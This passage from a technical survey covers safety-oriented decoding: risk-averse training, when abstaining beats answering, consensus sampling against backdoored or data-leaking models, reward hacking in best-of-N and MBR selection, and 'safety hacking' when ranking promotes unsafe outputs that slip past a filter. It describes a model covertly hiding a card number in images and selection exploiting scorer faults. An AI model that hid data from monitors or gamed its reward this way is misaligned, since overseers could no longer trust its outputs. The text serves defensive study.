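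One task was to continue film reviews so that they sounded positive. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before any training, −1.16 after ordinary training on the average reward, and −0.44 after risk-averse training. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, a score that is higher for less toxic text was 2.56 after ordinary training and 2.83 after risk-averse training. The risk-averse model became slightly worse at predicting good human-written reviews. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

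Such a score can improve without the text getting better, as a published example shows. The prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which scores high for sentiment but makes no sense as a review.

The tail in these results consists of the worst prompts, not the worst replies to a given prompt. A model can improve its typical reply to hostile prompts and still occasionally write something terrible. Liu and colleagues train models to improve their worst replies, using an objective that calculates CVaR over a model's possible replies to each prompt, then averages the result over prompts.

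They also trained a single model that takes the risk level α as an input, so the designer can make it more or less cautious without retraining. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's weights. They trained at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested at the levels in between. The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. The table shows its harmlessness scores, where higher is better.

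| Model | CVaR at 20% | CVaR at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No training, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained for a fixed level of 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained for a fixed level of 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for exactly the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained for each level separately. But the most cautious fixed model did almost as well at both levels, so this test showed little benefit from adjusting. The test scored only harmlessness, so it didn't measure how much caution reduced helpfulness. On the film reviews, where the score measured success at the task, the same cautious setting reached 0.79 at a level of 80%, compared with 0.90 for the adjustable model. These scores come from learned models, not people. Liu and colleagues leave open how a designer should choose α.

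### When abstaining has the highest expected utility

A decoder can treat abstention as one more candidate. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, has a utility of b if right and −L if wrong, and abstaining has a utility of a. Answering is better when

p × b − (1 − p) × L > a

which rearranges to

p > (a + L) / (b + L)

With b = 1, L = 9 and a = 0, the decoder should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Raising L to 99 raises the threshold to 99%. If L stays at 9 but abstaining has a utility of −1, the threshold drops to 80%. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, so that a = −L, the threshold is zero and the decoder should always answer. With several candidates, the decoder abstains when none has an expected utility above a.

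Simeone notes two ways of setting a. A designer can assign abstention a fixed penalty, or use the utility of whatever happens next. If the system refers the question to a doctor who is right 97% of the time, and the delay costs 0.2, then with the first set of numbers

a = 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 9 − 0.2 = 0.5

and the decoder should answer only if it is more than 95% sure. The better the fallback, the more often the system should use it.

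The choice between the mean and CVaR also affects whether a model should abstain. Suppose answer B in the opening example is unavailable and abstaining has a utility of 0. Answer A has the higher expected utility, at 4 against 0, but abstaining has the higher CVaR at 10%, at 0 against −50. However, abstaining can also do severe harm, as the NOHARM benchmark showed. If abstaining has a utility of −60 in one state out of ten and 0 in the others, its CVaR at 10% is −60, and A is better by both measures.

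### Returning only what several models could have written

All these calculations need a scorer that can recognize harm, and some harms leave no visible trace in the output. A model could hide a stolen card number in an ordinary-looking picture, or plant a security hole in a long program, in ways that inspection provably can't detect. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for such cases that uses no utility function. It needs k models, an assumption that at least s of them are safe, and a limit of R rounds. In each round, the program

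1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it;
2. calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to exactly that output;
3. returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.

If it hasn't returned anything after R rounds, it abstains. The program doesn't need to know which models are safe.

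For example, suppose s = 2 and three models give an output probabilities of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01. The average of the two smallest is 0.01 and the average of all three is about 0.107, so if the output is drawn, its chance of being accepted in that round is 0.01/0.107, or about 9%. If a second model also gave it 0.30, the chance would be 76%, and if all three did, the program would always accept it. An output that only one model is likely to write is therefore rarely accepted, whether that model is malicious or just better than the others.

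The chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof starts with the chance of drawing a given output from a randomly chosen model, which is the output's average probability across all k models. This average cancels the denominator in the acceptance rule, so the chance of drawing and accepting the output in one round is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That is at most its average probability under the s safest models, because no s models can have a lower average than the s smallest probabilities. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives the bound. For example, if two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a million times, then with s = 2 and ten rounds the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

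Another result limits how much information a malicious model can leak. Kalai and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models, then using a process that depends on the other models to either return one of those outputs or abstain. With four rounds there are five possible choices, which can convey at most about 2.3 bits, far too little for a card number.

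The price is abstention. Let Z be the chance that a single round returns something. The abstention rate is then

(1 − Z)ᴿ

If most of the models are safe, Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The program then abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and at most 0.5% with 50, but the limit on risk is five times as high with 50 rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case.

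Low overlap limits this method on ordinary text. If two models answer "yes" or "no", and one answers "no" 90% of the time and the other 80%, their overlap is 0.9. If they write paragraphs, they may agree completely in meaning but almost never give similar probabilities to the same wording. Small differences in style accumulate, so the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. MBR decoding avoids this problem by comparing texts with a similarity measure, but it loses the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues suggest raising the overlap by having large models supply only short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text.

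The guarantee also depends on the safe models being safe for the given prompt. It works well against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. It works less well against jailbreaks, since the same wording often works on many models at once, and it would not stop a false belief that all the models share. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so risk and leaked information can build up over repeated use. The theory also counts every abstention as safe, which is wrong wherever a refusal can hurt someone.

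Kalai and colleagues ran a small test of consensus sampling with three image sources. Two sampled normally from an image model, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number one time in three. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts, though a true failure rate of up to 12% is still possible with so few. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and not at all with four. Because the two ordinary sources were the same model, they overlapped completely, so the test didn't address the method's main difficulty, which is limited overlap between safe sources.

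### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for abstaining too often and for failing when unsafe models cooperate. Such models can make the program reject safe outputs by giving those outputs very low probabilities. The paper proposes a revision, reliable consensus sampling, that keeps a record of rejected outputs. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs, choosing those that came closest to acceptance. It scores each one by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models give it, and returns the output with the highest score.

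The paper compares the two methods in simulations based on the output probabilities of real language models. The table shows averages over many settings, first with unsafe models in the minority and then with unsafe models that cooperate. The last row is the remainder, assuming the published safe rate counts an abstention as a failure.

| Outcome | Original | Revision | Original, cooperating | Revision, cooperating |
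|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Abstention | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Output from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The revision gives far more answers, and a larger share of them comes from safe models, which the paper presents as a large gain in safety. But a user would also receive an unsafe model's output about twice as often, because the original method abstained in many of those cases.

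The revised guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It adds a term for the risk of the fallback step, multiplied by (1 − Z)ᴿ, the chance of reaching that step. The proof treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)ᴿ is also the original method's abstention rate, which was 72% in the paper's simulations, so the revised method would have used the fallback for most answers.

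To compare the two using the abstention threshold, suppose an output from a safe model has a utility of 1, one from an unsafe model has a utility of −L, and abstaining has a utility of 0. When unsafe models are in the minority, the revision has a higher expected utility than both the original and abstaining if L is below 4.8. Above 4.8, always abstaining is best, because both methods have a negative expected utility. The original is never the best choice in these simulations, because more than a quarter of the answers it gave came from unsafe models.

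## How selection exploits errors in the utility function

A decoder that returns the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick good answers, but also answers that the scorer overrates. The more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Taking the maximum over imperfect scores is enough to cause this, even if the language model isn't deceptive.

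### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose each candidate's true utility and the scorer's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum. The best of 100 candidates then has an average score of about 3.5, half of which is error, so its true utility averages only 1.8. A perfect scorer would have found an answer worth 2.5. In general, if true utility has a variance of σ² and the error has a variance of τ²,

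share of the winning score that is error = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

An inflated score doesn't by itself make the selected answer worse. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, the selected answer's true utility keeps rising as the pool grows. It can fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, but a fault makes it give the remaining one a score of 10 when its true utility is an unremarkable 0. The table shows averages for the selected answer.

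| Candidates | Normal errors, score | Normal errors, true utility | Rare fault, score | Rare fault, true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 candidates, at least one almost always triggers the fault, and the real gain disappears. Yet the faulty scorer's average squared error is only 0.1, a tenth that of the scorer with normal errors. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work when used to select from many candidates.

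If the utility function penalizes harm, the selected answer tends to be more harmful than it appears. Suppose the score is benefit − w × harm, the scorer measures benefit exactly, and benefit, true harm and the error in the harm estimate are independent standard normals. With w = 1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates appears 2.9 units less harmful than an average candidate but is only 1.4 units less harmful. With w = 10, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. The larger weight reduces true harm further, but half of the apparent reduction is error in both cases. A designer who checks the output with the same harm scorer will see only the apparent reduction.

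When MBR averages a metric's scores over pseudo-references, random errors in individual comparisons cancel out as the number of pseudo-references grows. But if the metric scores a candidate too highly because of its style, whichever pseudo-reference it is compared with, the average keeps the whole error.

### What human raters found

Metric bias is the form reward hacking takes in MBR decoding. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag ran the main human test of it in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 128 translations of each source text. They then selected among the translations by MBR decoding with various metrics, and by best-of-N with quality-estimation metrics, which compare a translation with its source, without a reference.

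In automatic tests on 14 language pairs, the translations selected with each metric scored best on that metric. They also scored relatively well on similar metrics. Compared with greedy decoding, selecting with the neural metric MetricX lowered the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, from 82.3 to 85.5. But BLEU, which measures word overlap, fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

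The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: from English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and from Chinese into English. The same rater marked the errors in every translation of a segment, so a strict rater would not put one method at a disadvantage. The marked errors determined each translation's score, from 0 (no errors) to 25.

Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, raters found the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones, including MetricX's choices from Chinese into English. Other neural metrics had rated these translations significantly better. Many studies try to avoid metric bias by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another, but that would not have worked here.

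Selecting translations with a single metric often made them more fluent but less accurate. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX lowered the average score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 and raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. Trading accuracy for fluency is particularly worrying for a decoder meant to prevent harm, because readers are less likely to notice a mistake in a fluent sentence.

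### Combining several metrics

An ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding. The decoder ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble combined neural and word-overlap metrics, all licensed for commercial use. Across the six language pairs, raters rated its choices significantly better than greedy decoding's (p < 0.001), and it had the best result of any method in every pair except English to Hindi. In the seller example, two other metrics gave the mistranslation a low score, and the ensembles avoided it.

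The table shows average error scores for six kinds of text, where lower is better.

| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
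| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The ensemble did slightly worse than greedy decoding on news in both language pairs. Its advantage is an average over many texts, and each translation had only one rater.

Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. In the example with normal errors, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the true utility of the best of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise only to 2.0. Learned harm scorers may well have correlated errors, since developers often train them on the same datasets of human judgments.

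In earlier human evaluations, selecting with a single metric beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from better fluency and style, which newer models already achieve without selection. Raters preferred Gemini's greedy translations to the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. If they are right about the earlier gains, selection with an imperfect metric will become less useful as models improve, because translations will have fewer real flaws to remove while the metric will have just as many errors to exploit.

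### Removing noise from the comparisons

The problem occurs in several forms of MBR decoding. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) selected among 256 English-to-German translations from a small model and evaluated the results with six automatic metrics. Compared with a baseline without MBR decoding, ordinary MBR decoding with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. A faster version, which estimates most of the comparisons from a sample, raised BLEURT by 6.9 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Model-based MBR, which weights pseudo-references by their probability, raised BLEURT by 7.5 and lowered BLEU by 1.8.

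A lower BLEU score is weak evidence of a worse translation, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. When COMET was the utility, four of the five other metrics improved, but by less than COMET did. The results show that the metric used for selection exaggerates the improvement, but human ratings would be needed to tell whether the translations got worse.

The study also states that a larger pool aggravates the problem. This is to be expected for candidates, because the decoder picks the one with the highest score, and more candidates give it more errors to choose from. The main experiments didn't test this, however, because they always used 256 candidates. They varied the number of pseudo-references, and raising it from 4 to 256 in ordinary MBR decoding improved the average score on the other metrics for every utility. Extra pseudo-references make each candidate's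 average more precise.

Soetedjo and colleagues propose filtering the table of comparisons before averaging it. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns, each consisting of one number per candidate multiplied by one number per pseudo-reference. They keep the strongest one, two or three patterns and discard the rest as noise. With BLEURT as the utility and only the strongest pattern kept, BLEURT fell by 1.0 from its inflated level and BLEU rose by 0.6. The other metrics rose by an average of 0.21 standardized units. This gain fell to 0.12 with two patterns and 0.06 with three. With COMET as the utility and 256 pseudo-references, the average gain was at most 0.03, and with BLEU as the utility the method made the results worse.

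SVD can smooth out odd scores in individual comparisons, but a consistent bias is harder to remove. If a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, the error adds a constant to that candidate's whole row, a simple pattern that SVD tends to keep.

### Why more candidates can make best-of-N worse

Best-of-N is vulnerable to the same errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the damage depends on the reward model and on the language model that writes the candidates. They measure the reward model's error, ε, by squaring its errors on the language model's own answers, averaging the squares and taking the root. They also define coverage, C, which compares the model with an ideal one:

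C = the average of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over answers y from the ideal model

Here π\* is the ideal model's probability and π₀ is the actual model's. If the ideal model always gives the same answer, and the actual model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. A high C means good answers are rare in the samples.

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough compared with C, the regret of best-of-N, meaning its shortfall from the ideal model's expected reward, is at most a constant times

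R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + ε√N

The part that shrinks as N increases reflects the chance that the pool contains no good answer, and the part that grows reflects the reward model's errors. Best-of-N with 1,000 candidates can find an error that affects one answer in 1,000, and an error that rare can be very large without raising the average error much. In the example of the faulty scorer, ε² is 0.1, so for N = 1,000 the term ε√N equals 10, the size of the fault.

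No selection rule can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for every rule there are cases in which the regret is at least ε√C/4, which is 0.125 when C = 100 and ε = 0.05. Best-of-N can do worse than this limit requires. Even with the best choice of N, its regret can be on the order of the cube root of Cε², whereas the best possible rule achieves the square root. If Cε² is 0.001, these are 0.1 and about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

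Khalaf and colleagues ask when true reward must rise and then fall as the number of candidates, N, grows. They rank answers by percentile of the proxy score. The selected answer's percentile u has density N × uᴺ⁻¹, so with 100 candidates, 63% of selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. For large N, the outcome therefore depends on how true reward changes with the proxy score near the top of the range. True reward rises and then falls, which is reward hacking, if higher scores mean better answers at the bottom of the range and worse answers at the top. If the reverse is true, it falls at first and recovers later. It improves steadily if higher scores mean better answers at both ends, and declines from the start if they mean worse answers at both.

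These four outcomes follow from a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem holds if true reward rises to a single peak and then declines as the score increases, but it is stated for any relationship between the two, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and useless otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer is 0.5ᴺ + 0.99ᴺ − 0.9ᴺ. It falls from 59% with one candidate to 37% with three, rises to 71% with 25, and drops back to 37% with 100. In such cases, a designer who raises N until quality first drops might stop far too soon.

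### Hedging on the number of candidates

If only the highest scores are misleading, the simplest remedy is to compare fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and also study two softer versions. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with probability growing exponentially with its score, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors high scores. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt.

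The tuning program HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It finds the setting at which selecting more strongly for the proxy score stops increasing true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is where proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers, and beyond that point higher-scoring answers are no better on average.

In one experiment, researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, within the top 5%, true reward fell as the score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the right temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. The researchers also trained small reward models on judgments from a larger one, which they treated as the true reward. With 25% of the labels wrong, some of the small models led to reward hacking, and tuned hedging stopped at the point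 where true reward peaked. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the score and return an ordinary sample.

Requiring true rewards is a serious limitation when the utility concerns harm. When N is 100, most selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, but a random sample of 1,000 labeled answers contains only about ten from that range. If dangerous errors are rare even there, those ten may include none.

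### Pessimistic sampling

Instead of limiting the number of candidates, a decoder can limit how much it favors any one answer. In the method that Huang and colleagues propose, called inference-time pessimism, the probability of returning an answer is

π₀(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β)

where r is the proxy reward. The program sets the cutoff λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It discards answers that score below the cutoff and accepts others with a probability that grows in proportion to the excess. A higher β keeps the output closer to the model's normal behavior.

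This rule can multiply an answer's original probability by no more than about R/β, however many samples the program draws. If the limit is 10, a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 will appear in at most 1% of outputs. With the right β, the method achieves regret within a constant factor of the best possible. For a fixed β, its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, unlike best-of-N's.

The measured benefits were smaller than the theory might suggest. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. Both rules could use up to 8,192 candidates.

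| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% |

Only the difference for OASST on GSM8K clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. The comparison also favors pessimism because it uses the best β for each case but doesn't tune N for best-of-N. Replacing OASST with a better reward model made far more difference than changing the selection rule. Huang and colleagues suspect that questions with a single correct result are an easy case for best-of-N, and that pessimism would help more where the quality of the whole answer matters.

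### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic sampling holds back every answer by the same rule, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the risk of error for each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network should predict poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts its weighted prediction error from the reward.

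They trained the network on answers that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to GSM8K training problems, without labels marking which were correct. They then tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy with OASST as the reward model, first at the best number of candidates and then with 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
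|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty on unfamiliar answers prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward, which means that the reward model was making the selection worse, and a penalty of this kind cannot make such a reward model useful.

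Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since the prompts asked for the final answer in a set format. In a published example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 was a long, wrong solution without that format, while the penalty favored a short, correct one with it. Familiarity was a good sign of correctness on this task, but it isn't a reliable sign of safety. Dangerous advice is familiar if a model gives it often, and a correct warning about a rare drug reaction might be penalized because it is unfamiliar.

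The method also depends on the network being imperfect. A larger network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected worse answers, apparently because it also predicted unusual answers well. Yu and colleagues suggest that the approach would also work on safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning.

### When agreement protects against hacking

Agreement with other samples is another way to spot suspicious answers. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add an MBR term to the reward:

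score = r(x, y) + β × average similarity of y to the sampled answers

When the weight β on the similarity term is 0, the method is best-of-N, and when β is very large, it is MBR decoding. The answer with the highest average similarity to the samples is provably the one closest to the whole set of samples in Wasserstein distance, so the term favors answers close to what the model usually writes. Penalizing low probability instead did not improve on best-of-N in most cases, perhaps because probability is so sensitive to exact wording.

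The experiments used up to 128 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model or a smaller one. Three reward models served as proxies, and scores from a stronger one, Eurus, were treated as the true reward. The proxy scores correlated only moderately with Eurus's, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. The combined score beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings, including on prompts designed to test harmlessness. Ten examples with true rewards were enough to choose a β that beat best-of-N. However, Eurus is also a learned model, and the study used no human ratings.

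The best β varied widely. For one proxy, it was 0.05 on prompts that test helpfulness and 2 on prompts that test harmlessness, so a designer can't use one value for every purpose. β also limits how much protection the term can give. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, agreement can offset a scoring error no larger than β, so a β of 2 wouldn't offset a fault that adds 10 points to a strange answer.

Selecting the candidate that agrees most with the other samples works best against errors that affect rare answers. It fails when many samples share the mistake. Kovacs and colleagues suggest this as one reason why single metrics made translations less accurate. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so a fluent error that many samples contain gets a high score. Their human evaluation is also the most direct test of whether agreement is enough, because MBR decoding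 selects entirely by agreement. With a single metric, it did not reliably beat greedy decoding.

Agreement among the samples can outweigh a correct reward. In the earlier example where 70% of the samples comply with a harmful request, a harmful answer had an average similarity of 0.56 and a refusal 0.24. Suppose a reward model correctly rates the refusal 0.3 higher. With β = 0.5, the decoder returns the refusal. With β = 1, it returns the harmful answer, which scores 0.56 to the refusal's 0.54. If 70% of the samples had refused and the reward model had wrongly rated the harmful answer 0.3 higher, β = 1 would have corrected the mistake.

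## When a safety filter is followed by ranking

A system can also handle safety and quality in separate steps. One learned model filters out every candidate it rates as unsafe, and a reward model ranks the rest. Unlike with a weighted score, a rejected answer can't win, however helpful it is. But the filter sometimes lets unsafe answers through, and the reward model may rank one of them first.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze this procedure, which they call constrained best-of-N, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The program draws N candidates, keeps those with a safety score of at least b, and returns the one with the highest reward. If none passes, it abstains. Safety hacking occurs when the returned output is unsafe despite having passed the filter. Abstaining never counts as safety hacking, so the analysis leaves out any harm from refusing.

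### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking requires contamination, meaning that some unsafe outputs pass the filter. Ranking can then cause amplification, meaning that it returns those outputs more often than a random choice among the accepted candidates would.

The simplest case has only two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe, and the filter accepts both. The model writes the unsafe one with probability ε, and the reward model scores it slightly higher. The program then returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the candidates, so

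P(unsafe output) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 0.01, the probability of returning an unsafe output is 1% for one candidate, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If the program chose randomly among the accepted candidates, the probability would stay at 1% for any N. If the reward model scored the safe output higher, the program would return an unsafe one only when all N candidates were unsafe, which has a probability of εᴺ.

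Both models can be very accurate on average in this example. The filter's root-mean-square error is b√ε, or 0.095 for a threshold of 0.95. The reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, since any difference in score can decide a ranking. A filter that let through a tenth as many unsafe outputs would lower the risk, but sampling 1,000 candidates would bring it back to 63%.

### The general result

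Real outputs have a range of scores, so the general result compares how often safe and unsafe outputs score very high. For any score t, let s(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u(t) be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If at least one accepted unsafe candidate scores above t and no accepted safe one does, the program has to return an unsafe output. Therefore

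P(unsafe output) ≥ (1 − s(t))ᴺ − (1 − s(t) − u(t))ᴺ

In the two-output case, setting t to the safe output's score makes s(t) = 0 and u(t) = ε, which gives the formula above. The main theorem describes what happens as N grows. If there are thresholds t_N for which

N × s(t_N) → 0 and N × u(t_N) → ∞

then the probability of returning an unsafe output tends to 1. In words, safety hacking becomes certain if, as the pool grows, there is always some score that many unsafe candidates exceed and practically no safe ones do. A matching upper bound shows that the risk tends to 0 if safe and unsafe trade places in this condition.

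The theorem is about a single prompt. If the condition holds for 5% of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe outputs eventually reaches at least 5%. The proof also requires independent samples, so it doesn't cover methods such as InferenceGuard that select partial texts during generation.

A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows the effect when the reward model is noisier on unsafe outputs. In it, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe but accepted, and 60% were correctly rejected. The safe outputs had a true reward of 0.8, and the reward model's errors on them had a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe outputs that passed had a true reward of 0.2, and the errors on them had a standard deviation of 1.0. A score of 1.6 is therefore four standard deviations above the true reward for a safe output but only 1.4 for an unsafe one, so unsafe outputs outnumber safe ones by about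 65 to 1 among accepted outputs that score above 1.6.

The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors on unsafe outputs also had a standard deviation of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by the time there were 32 candidates, even though the filter let through just as many unsafe outputs.

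### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested the effect on real text with 714 prompts from three public safety benchmarks and 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, was used to label which responses were unsafe.

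An unsafe response can win either because every accepted candidate is unsafe or because it outscores the best safe one. The table shows how often each happens for pools of 256. Figures are shares of the cases in which the program returned an answer, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | No safe rival | Outscored a safe rival |
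|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, unsafe answers became more common as the pool of candidates grew, although the pool nearly always contained a safe alternative. Beaver's own scores rose with the number of candidates, but the answers got worse ratings from GPT-5-mini, which was told to give unsafe or useless answers a low score.

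The increase in the ShieldGemma test, from 12.1% to 14.8%, is much smaller than in the simulation and modest compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. When both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter, ranking selected an unsafe one about 35% of the time, which implies that both were present for roughly 39% of the prompts. For most of the other prompts, no unsafe response had passed, so ranking could not select one. Because the prompts came from safety benchmarks, none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

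### Why a different reward model reversed the trend

Replacing Beaver with Skywork, a newer reward model, cut the unsafe rate at 256 candidates from 13.4% to 6.8%. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels stayed the same, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Among the accepted responses, Beaver gave very high scores to unsafe ones more often than to safe ones, and Skywork did the opposite.

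The training data may explain this, though Wachi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. For the Beaver model in *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the reward model only on the helpfulness rankings. By that standard, a complete answer to a harmful request is better than a refusal. They deliberately left harm out of the reward model because a separate cost model was meant to penalize it. When a filter replaces the cost model, a harmful answer that passes the filter receives no penalty for harm in the ranking.

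Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained Skywork on comparisons of overall quality between 26 million pairs of responses from many public datasets. The version used here scored 96.7% on the safety section of one reward-model benchmark and 82.8% on a best-of-N test of harmlessness in another, so it can lower the ranking of some of the unsafe responses that the filter missed. The two models also differ in their underlying language model and amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating helpfulness from safety.

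The result also does not show that Skywork would remain safe with larger pools. A pool of 256 is unlikely to include a response that occurs once in 10,000 samples, and the theorem depends on the most extreme scores.

### What the safety label can show

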